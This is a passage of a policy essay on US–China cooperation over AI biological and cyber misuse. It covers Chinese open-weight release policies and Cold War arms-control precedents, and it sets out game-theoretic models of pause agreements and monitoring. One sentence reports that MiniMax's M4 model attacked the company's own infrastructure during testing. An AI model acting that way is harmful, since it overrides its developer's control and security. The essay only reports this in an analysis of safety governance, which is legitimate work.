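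In state-funded research that Cheung and Wang describe, Huang Li calls for a stricter rule that is closer to the American concern. It would bar developers from publishing any model weights that someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. If Beijing adopted and enforced this rule, it would remove much of the American case for an agreement on the biological risks of open-weight models.

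A senior engineer at Zhipu took the opposite view, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China's security, and that the Americans, who have it, already have better models. This argument may hold for a massive cyberattack, but it is weak for biology, where a small team might need only a few weeks of good advice from a single copy of a model and could rent the hardware to run it.

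Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may decide that models with Mythos-like cyber and biological risks are too dangerous to release openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that some Chinese models will close and others will stay open. By late July the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian account was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, which suggests that officials were at least comfortable with it, although it hadn't become law.

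### What companies have started to do

Until recently, Chinese developers published little about dangerous capabilities. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks but released no details. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, noted that American companies publish such assessments partly because they help them raise money. Chinese companies worried that the same information would damage confidence in their products. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that publishes no tests has run none or has kept the results private.

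DeepSeek became more open on December 3, 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy names chemical and biological risks as one of four areas of concern, next to cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will now approve a model's online service and its weights separately, so that clearing one doesn't clear the other. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out the three tiers, which DeepSeek applies in each risk area:

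| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Further analysis of red lines, strict mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of an adequate safety margin below the red line |

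DeepSeek says that, for every model it plans to publish, it will run tests without the filters that protect its online service. This is an improvement, but the tests also need to cover copies that someone has retrained to stop refusing harmful requests.

The tiers have a weakness because they compare each model with what other companies have already released. Every time a rival publishes something more dangerous, DeepSeek can publish more with less scrutiny. If the strongest open model already gave serious help with a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would land in the lowest tier. The ordinary tests might still stop it, but the policy would be much safer if it also set an absolute limit on the biological help an open model could give. DeepSeek's own staff will sit on the committee, with outside experts joining when needed. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when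 they conflict with commercial interests.

Other developers have held back hacking abilities. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). MiniMax went further with its M4 model in December. In the company's tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and would give them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China.

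These steps and Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 make it hard to argue that Chinese companies ignore safety. But they have mostly concerned hacking. Cyberattacks already harm both American and Chinese banks, while nobody has yet traced an epidemic to an AI model.

### Beijing's complaints about Washington

Chinese officials see American policy as an attempt to hold their country back. After Kimi K3 came out and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism", roughly meaning that Washington uses its dominance to deny the technology to others. Xiao lists other grievances, including American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment, and possible security reviews of Chinese models.

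The complaint is partly fair, because the House chairmen want to push Chinese open-weight models out of sensitive uses and promote American ones, even though a terrorist could misuse either kind. But Beijing does similar things. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its staff from using Claude.

State media go further and treat American safety warnings as a cover for commercial interests. In Global Times, Ma objects to Amodei's remark in early December that American companies shouldn't pause unless China joined a global pause, and quotes an academic who calls this using security as an instrument. The example is strange, since the pause Amodei described would also bind American companies. The suspicion could still make Chinese officials distrust warnings sent through the incident channel.

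### The United Nations and a new body in Shanghai

Alongside its support for UN-led governance, Beijing gathered 29 countries in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which promises to respect the UN Charter. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the new body as a way for China to lead the drafting of international rules. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing also set up to offer developing countries something before Washington did. WAICO mainly offers access to AI models instead of the loans the bank offered.

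Beijing could find it harder to restrict its best models if it has told poorer countries that open weights are China's gift to them, because holding those models back would look like the technological exclusion it accuses Washington of. But Chinese officials might accept a biological safety standard from WAICO or the UN more easily than the same standard from the United States. Sun insists that cooperation between the two powers shouldn't become a "G2" that decides for everyone else.

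### Whether Beijing only wants relief from controls

McGuire and other critics think China uses safety talks to ask for technology. If that were China's only aim, its officials would keep bringing up chips, lose interest in the talks when Washington tightened its controls, and do little about safety at home unless they got something in return.

They do bring up chips, as the Americans who were in Geneva complained. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of dialogue. This is a much smaller request than asking Washington to lift existing restrictions, but it would still give Beijing a reason to always have a round of talks scheduled.

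The evidence fits the other two predictions less well. At Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety despite Washington's new rule on renting chips. Chinese regulators wrote three versions of their safety framework without any American concession, and DeepSeek and MiniMax restricted their releases while American controls tightened. China's few orders for H200 chips also count against the claim, although Beijing may be holding out for better chips or for the machines that make them.

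Beijing probably cares about some of the dangers but also wants relief from export controls, and will ask for that relief when discussing the dangers. Xiao admits that China hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda or specific goals for the dialogue, which makes its intentions harder to judge. An American negotiator could find out by offering talks on biological testing alone, with chips excluded, and seeing whether China took part.

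### Conduct that would reveal Beijing's priorities

The best evidence would be a decision to sacrifice downloads, influence and commercial advantage for safety, such as regulators stopping a leading developer from publishing a popular model because it gave too much help with biology. Biology is a better test than hacking. A state has many uses for a model that can break into computers, so it may keep one back for its own benefit, but it has little use for one that helps amateurs make pathogens. MiniMax's decision about M4 is ambiguous for this reason.

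The details of any restriction could also help show Beijing's motive. If it blocked foreign downloads of a model's weights but let any Chinese company use them, it would probably be protecting its technology. Safety would be the more likely motive if it also limited access at home and let outside biosecurity experts check the results.

It would also be a strong sign if regulators required developers to test for biological misuse, with the filters off, before publishing weights, even for models intended only for users abroad. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, China quietly expands its licensing to check hacking ability as well as political content, and the same process could cover biology. Chinese developers already know how to submit a model for approval, so the extra burden would be fairly small. If regulators still left biology out after warning about it in their own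 guidance, that would also be informative.

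## What earlier agreements between rivals show

The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on weapons throughout the Cold War, although neither trusted the other. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained how this was possible. They wrote that a country's military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, keep down the cost and danger of preparing for one, and limit the damage if it happens.

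Arms control in this sense includes any military cooperation between potential enemies with these aims, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons, as McDonnell (2023) notes in *Working with the Adversary*. McDonnell studied three early American attempts at nuclear cooperation with Moscow and found that agreements were more likely to last when neither side expected to gain on the other, leaders were thinking years ahead, and cheating was hard to hide. One of the three was President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other fly over its territory, which Moscow refused within two weeks. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* points out that the United States, as an open society, had fewer secrets to protect and so had less to lose from inspection.

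### The Hotline and the test ban

The 1963 Hotline Agreement was meant to reduce the risk that an accident or misunderstanding would start a nuclear war. Its text, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), set up a teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow, with a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Neither gave up any weapons, and they didn't need inspectors because both would notice if the line stopped working. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line so that Moscow wouldn't misread the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

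According to the American paper that proposed the Washington–Moscow hotline, the two sides didn't need to list in advance every situation in which they might use it. This is mildly encouraging for the US–China incident channel, which has no published threshold. But a president can recognise a military crisis unaided, while a biological incident may take a biologist to identify. The 1963 negotiators also settled practical details, including a year's supply of spare parts. Washington and Beijing have yet to settle such details for their channel.

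The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that August. Both sides feared radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, when scientists had expected eight million. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and made the crew ill. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, governments tried for eight years to agree on a ban, and the main obstacle was checking for secret underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. Moscow would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted at least seven.

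The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by leaving out the tests they couldn't verify. The treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side thought its existing equipment could detect a violation, and permits them underground. Once that was settled, negotiators finished the text in ten days. Both countries then moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. France and China never signed.

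Governments also had motives besides fallout for banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Cameron (2020) explains in *What History Can Teach* that the ban made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, a prospect Moscow dreaded, and that Moscow implicitly agreed in return to leave West Berlin alone. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's nuclear superiority because Americans were better at underground testing. An AI agreement might also need to give each government some benefit unrelated to safety.

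The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty or agreed inspections. On August 30, 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States took another two weeks to restart. Under an AI pause, too, a country that had prepared to resume could gain a head start on one that hadn't.

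### Rules for ships and locks for bombs

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and aircraft flew threateningly close. Both navies feared that a collision could turn into a battle. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required vessels shadowing them to keep a safe distance. It limited the navies' freedom to harass each other but didn't require either to give up ships. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying, and the two sides raised complaints through naval attachés and then at an annual meeting.

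The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, four months after the invasion, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US Navy's leadership considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A government lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and that a delay might let the Soviets claim the Americans had broken the agreement. The delegation went but skipped the more lavish entertainment. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviets stopped when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, and that the Americans had changed how their own pilots approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he said incidents were far less frequent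 than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

The United States and China signed a similar agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, including annual consultations, but left out a system of signals that the Americans and Soviets had developed for ships at sea. The agreement didn't prevent a 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter that killed the Chinese pilot. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the consultations to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Rivalry has also derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, NTI reports, although the two countries opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing ten years ago. The main danger for the incident channel may therefore be that one government suspends it to punish the other for something unrelated, just when both need it.

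Washington also directly helped Moscow make its nuclear weapons safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the Americans gained from better Soviet locks. They gave up some secrecy and asked for no inspections, but they would have been little worse off if Moscow had ignored the designs.

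This is the most attractive precedent for sharing AI safety techniques, but it has limits. RAND reports that American officials decided against giving Pakistan the same help because they feared it would keep its weapons closer to readiness if they were safer. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), complex safety technology is much harder to share than a simple idea, because explaining it can expose secrets and so requires more trust. Advice on which biological abilities to test AI models for is closer to a simple idea. Helping a Chinese company build better safeguards into its model would probably reveal more about how American models work.

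### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had much stricter checks. Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened Western Europe, and American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so leaders would have had very little time to decide whether a warning was real. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

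Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched crews destroy them and visited at short notice. For 13 years they also kept a continuous watch outside one missile plant in each country. This was a major change from 1955, and it suggests that a government that refuses inspectors may later accept them. But the change took 32 years and a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race.

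Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also complained that China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned. The treaty had still removed a whole class of weapons from Europe for about three decades, so its collapse doesn't make it a failure.

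### The Biological Weapons Convention

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States then backed the convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep pathogens for vaccines, defence and other peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore depend on its owners' intentions.

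A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this weak arrangement because it had already decided to give up the weapons and thought they had little military use. The Soviet violation, though extraordinary, therefore harmed the United States less than a secret nuclear build-up would have.

Moscow expanded its programme instead of closing it. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation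 plausible, and nobody could send inspectors to establish the cause.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to let each other visit suspicious sites, but the visits stopped within a few years without reaching Russia's military laboratories.

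The United States and the Soviet Union both had an interest in keeping biological weapons away from other countries. Soviet leaders evidently also saw an advantage in having these weapons themselves, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for routine inspections, gave them little reason to expect that anyone could prove they had them. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might not have found every violation, but they could have made that excuse harder to believe.

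CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to keep biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many had feared they would. That seems fair, although the weapons' unpredictability must also have deterred governments. Even a treaty that discourages most countries can fail to stop a powerful one that is determined to cheat.

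### Why the attempt to add inspections failed

The Soviet revelations, and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded governments to try to repair the convention. They began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages with three main elements:

- Countries would declare laboratories and factories that could be relevant to biological weapons.
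- International staff would make occasional visits to declared sites.
- A country that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that further changes couldn't save it. American officials argued that visits to listed laboratories wouldn't catch a cheater, who could simply leave a small one off the list. They said the visits could also expose American research on biological defences and the trade secrets of American drug companies, which make up a large part of the world's industry. Supporters, including close American allies, thought the protocol would at least make cheating harder and riskier. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed. Several other countries, including China and Iran, had also been an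 obstacle because they wanted looser controls on trade in biological equipment as part of the deal.

McDonnell recommends checks intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become spying. The United States objected that the protocol failed on both counts. AI laboratories would have almost the same fears as drug companies, because their most valuable secrets would be on the computers that inspectors might want to see.

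A new working group, which decides by consensus, has been trying to strengthen the convention since 2022. By the second day of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft report, CBW Events records. Russia and Iran had been raising objections. The United States questioned wording that would make verification legally binding and wanted to delete a reference to biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. China defended the reference. By the end of the week, 51 years after the convention took effect, delegates had agreed on almost all the text about what talks on verification might cover, CBW Events reported. The convention still has no way to verify compliance, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group when it met again on December 7, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological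 weapons* (2026).

### What this means for misuse by non-state groups

An AI agreement aimed at terrorists would avoid the problem that did most to undermine the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government broke the convention because it wanted biological weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants an extremist or a disgruntled biologist to have a biological weapon, and neither would gain by secretly protecting that person. Hacking would be harder to agree on. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the two countries are unlikely to give up AI abilities with military or intelligence value.

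A more likely failure is that a government neglects to enforce the agreement at home. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade in 1993, when the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. The attack failed, and the police learned of it only after the sect released nerve gas on the subway two years later. The Japanese government did not want to shelter the sect. The convention requires each member to prevent such activity on its territory, but nobody checks how well members do this.

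A government that had agreed to make developers test for biological misuse could fail in the same way. It might give the regulator too few biologists, or approve a popular model because its developer was important to the economy. Commercial pressure is probably a weaker motive for breaking an agreement than the Soviet army's ambitions for a secret weapons programme, but officials could give in to it without deciding to cheat.

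The 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for AI. An agreement on non-state misuse would need to verify that developers had tested models before publishing them and had withheld the dangerous ones, not that a country had no hidden weapons laboratory. It could also leave military research alone, which would remove one of the main American objections from 2001. But it would do nothing about a state using AI in a secret biological weapons programme, which the convention already bans but provides no way to detect.

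### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what is unlikely to work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in her review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese leaders could easily see proposals that ask China to accept limits while the United States keeps its lead in the same way.

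Governments owned the missiles, warships and test sites of the Cold War, so a leader who signed an agreement could order the armed forces to comply. But companies build frontier AI models, and as Sullivan observes, American developers also compete with one another, so more people have to take part in reducing the risk. Each government would have to turn its promise into domestic rules, and American companies could lobby Congress or go to court to block them. Beijing has more direct power over its companies, though it has used little of it on biological testing so far.

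AI's civilian uses create another difficulty. Sullivan sees a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model can speed up medical research and help someone do terrible harm. Biology has always had this problem, which is why the Biological Weapons Convention had to define a weapon partly by its purpose. An AI agreement can avoid some of the problem by restricting a particular dangerous ability and leaving general progress alone. Even then, a model with less knowledge of viruses may be worse at helping doctors.

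AI models are easy to copy, and this causes the most trouble for agreements like the missile treaty. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know that it was gone, but if a company deletes a model in front of them, a copy may survive on another drive. Copying is much less of a problem for a hotline or an exchange of safety advice.

The test ban suggests an unexpected advantage of open weights. A developer can train a model in secret, much as a country could try to hide an underground test, but publishing the weights is visible to everyone, like a test in the atmosphere. However, releasing a sufficiently dangerous model even once might do permanent harm, whereas a single illegal test wouldn't have ruined the test ban. Developers would therefore have to test models before publishing them, and the public copy could only be used to check afterward whether they had tested properly.

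AI develops faster than governments negotiate, which is a problem for every kind of agreement. The test ban took eight years to negotiate, and the latest talks on the Biological Weapons Convention have already taken four. Chinese developers now match American models within months, so rules written around a particular model or score would soon be out of date. Negotiators could instead define the danger they want to prevent, such as a model giving serious help to an untrained person trying to cause harm, and let experts update the tests several times a year. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because naval officers kept meeting to deal with new kinds of trouble. AI specialists would need to meet much more often than once a year.

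### Whether it takes a crisis

McGuire argues that China is sceptical of arms control partly because it never had anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He writes that US–Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive until that crisis in October 1962. The Hotline and the test ban followed within about nine months. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

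The Cuban missile crisis helped bring Washington and Moscow to agreement. In 1962 Moscow rejected a test ban very like the one it accepted a year later, and Cameron writes that failure in Cuba persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation could achieve no more. But the ideas came before the crisis. Washington had proposed better communications between leaders in April 1962, and Moscow did so in July. In 1959 both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allows inspections there.

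Other agreements came without a comparable shock. A series of dangerous encounters led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and no crisis prompted the Biological Weapons Convention or the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons. Governments seem able to agree on modest measures in ordinary times, but they may need a shock before they give up something they value.

A frightening event is also not enough to produce an agreement. Hiroshima was a greater shock than the Cuban missile crisis, but the Baruch Plan it led to failed. In 1969, border fighting with the Soviet Union made China's leaders fear a nuclear attack and leave Beijing. They responded by improving relations with the United States, not by seeking arms control. COVID-19 killed people in the United States and China, and the two governments spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. An epidemic that began with an AI model could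 lead to the same kind of blame, especially if each side suspected the other of building the model or releasing the pathogen.

McGuire would rather tighten export controls than wait for a disaster, but a smaller scare may also help bring governments to an agreement. The governments agreed to set up the incident channel only months after the alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026. Waiting for a larger scare would be especially dangerous with open-weight models, because nobody could recall the model that caused it.

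Officials can still prepare for the political opening that a crisis might bring. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Hotline only eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it helped that both governments had already set out the idea in writing. American and Chinese experts could draft a biological testing standard now, while neither government is ready to sign it.

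## When restraint serves both countries

The Soviet government saw an advantage in secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but had little to gain from breaking the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Game theorists describe such differences with payoff tables, which list what each side gets from every combination of choices. Blocking biological misuse of AI and pausing frontier AI development have very different payoffs, so an agreement on misuse would probably need much less enforcement than an agreement to pause.

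### Two payoff tables

Suppose each government decides whether to require its developers to block biological misuse by testing models before release and withholding dangerous ones. Blocking lowers a country's own payoff by 1 unit. A country that doesn't block lowers its own payoff and its rival's by 3 units each. These numbers, like those for the pause below, are illustrative. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

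| | China blocks misuse | China doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| US blocks misuse | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| US doesn't | −3, −4 | −6, −6 |

The United States does better by blocking, whether or not China does. If China blocks, the United States gets −1 by blocking and −3 by not blocking. If China doesn't block, those payoffs fall to −4 and −6. China faces the same choice, so neither government has a reason to cheat. Each country is still affected by the other's decision, because the rival's models cause it 3 units of harm if the rival doesn't block them. With payoffs like these, the "parallel" action that MacCarthy and Schonander favour could be enough, since a government that understood the danger would want to block regardless of what the other did.

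A pause in frontier development might look like this:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 60, 60 | −20, 100 |
| US advances | 100, −20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both countries prefer pausing together (60 each) to racing (0 each). If China pauses, the United States can get 100 by advancing. If China advances, the United States gets 0 by advancing too and −20 by waiting. China faces the same payoffs, so each government does better by advancing whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the idea to the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, the paper finds that the race could become such a dilemma.

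Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government that wants to race presumably believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous, because it could end in war, loss of control or damage to liberal democracy. Their view would lower the payoff for advancing alone, say from 100 to 40, so a government that trusted its rival to pause would want to pause too. It would advance only if it feared that its rival was advancing. They call this a trust dilemma.

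The disagreement is mostly about how much leaders value winning alone. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that he values it highly, which makes the pause a prisoner's dilemma for Washington. That could change if leaders came to fear their own laboratories' models as much as their rival's. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

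### What open weights change

The first table makes blocking misuse look easy because it assumes a country loses only 1 unit by doing so. For a popular open-weight model the loss could be much larger, since withholding the weights means giving up users, influence and free improvements from outside programmers. Suppose blocking means a loss of 4 units and the harm from misuse stays the same. A country that stops blocking avoids that loss and brings only 3 units of harm on itself, so it gains 1 while its rival loses 3. If both countries stop, each ends up with −6, compared with −4 if both block.

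Blocking has therefore become a prisoner's dilemma too. In this example, a country will block misuse on its own only if blocking costs less than the 3 units of harm that its models do to its own people. But each country suffers 6 units of harm from both countries' models together, so both gain from an agreement to block if it costs each of them less than that. If the cost is between 3 and 6 units, an agreement could be useful, but governments would be tempted to break it.

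The developer has even less reason to hold back, because it benefits commercially from publishing a model, while any epidemic the model helped start would mostly harm people with no connection to the company. Many of them would live in countries that have no frontier developer and don't appear in the table. A government may therefore have to force its companies to block misuse even when doing so benefits the country as a whole.

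The table also rests on the assumption that each unblocked model adds to the danger. This is doubtful for open-weight models, because an attacker needs only one good model. Once a Chinese developer has published a dangerous model, an American developer that withholds a similar one gives something up and protects hardly anyone. Reflection apparently reasoned this way when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, as did DeepSeek when it based its release tiers on the strongest model already available. So each country has a good reason to hold back only while the other does.

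Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem called the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. They apply it to superintelligence, but it fits open weights at least as well.

### How likely detection has to be

An agreement can hold even when a country would gain from undetected cheating, as long as its rival is likely enough to notice. Let G be what the country gains by cheating undetected, and L what it loses if its rival catches the cheating in time to respond, both compared with complying. Let p be the probability that the rival catches it in time.

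1. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL, because the country gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p.
2. Complying is worth 0 on this scale, so cheating doesn't pay if (1 − p)G − pL is 0 or less.
3. Rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

In the table for the pause, a country that cheats undetected gets 100 instead of 60, so G is 40. If the rival detects the cheating and restarts its own programme, both countries race and the cheater gets 0 instead of 60, so L is 60. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 40/(40 + 60), or 40 percent. If winning alone were worth 160 instead of 100, G would be 100 and the chance would have to be at least 62.5 percent. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why people who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power want much stricter monitoring.

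Discovering a secret programme after it has overtaken everyone else's is of little use, so p is the chance of discovering it in time. It must also be the cheater's own estimate, because good inspectors won't deter a government that wrongly believes it can hide from them, although they may still catch it. The rival must also be willing to respond, because a government that expects only a diplomatic complaint has very little to lose.

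For biological misuse, G is probably small, since skipping tests brings earlier releases but no military superiority. Finding a suitable punishment is harder. The United States can answer a broken pause by resuming its own development, but it can't sensibly answer a dangerous Chinese model by letting American companies publish dangerous ones too. It would need a different punishment, such as restrictions on the developer's products. If skipping tests gained a country 5 and the punishment set it back 20, a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

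### How fast a rival could catch up

The chance of catching a cheat in time depends on how much time there is. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who agree to pause, and calculates how that time shrinks as the pause goes on. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

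The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower. The parameter δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6 percent in Gan's main example. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Its own research is slower but speeds up as it acquires more compute and better models to help with the research.

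If the leader stops, the follower doesn't catch up in six months. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to cover the last part mostly with its own research. In a simpler version of the model, where own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead. In the main example too, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

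The leader has some room to pause alone. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. But that pause uses up the leader's whole lead. These figures also assume that the first country to finish makes the other's programme harmless. If both programmes run to completion, pausing alone reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

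A joint pause can last longer because neither side's models improve, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause must make the same progress as one that starts on the first day, but it has far more compute. It would therefore catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

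### When monitoring becomes too expensive

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus its own programme's restart time, which is zero in the main example. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for pausing together, 3.2 for a breakout (a secret advance) that the other side doesn't answer in time, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Compared with pausing together, an unanswered breakout gains a country 0.7 (G) and a race loses it 1.5 (L). Gan therefore finds that deterring a breakout requires a chance of detection of about 32 percent (0.7/2.2).

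At the start, monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a secret programme gives inspectors a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. As the window for catching it shrinks, they have to find it faster to keep the same chance, and after two years the average has to fall to 15 months. Faster monitoring costs more, and each country will pay for it only while the pause is still worth more than the payoff of 1.0 it would get from racing.

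| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can hold through month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then, the leader's scheduled restart at month 36 would come before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unacceptable from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a breakout, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

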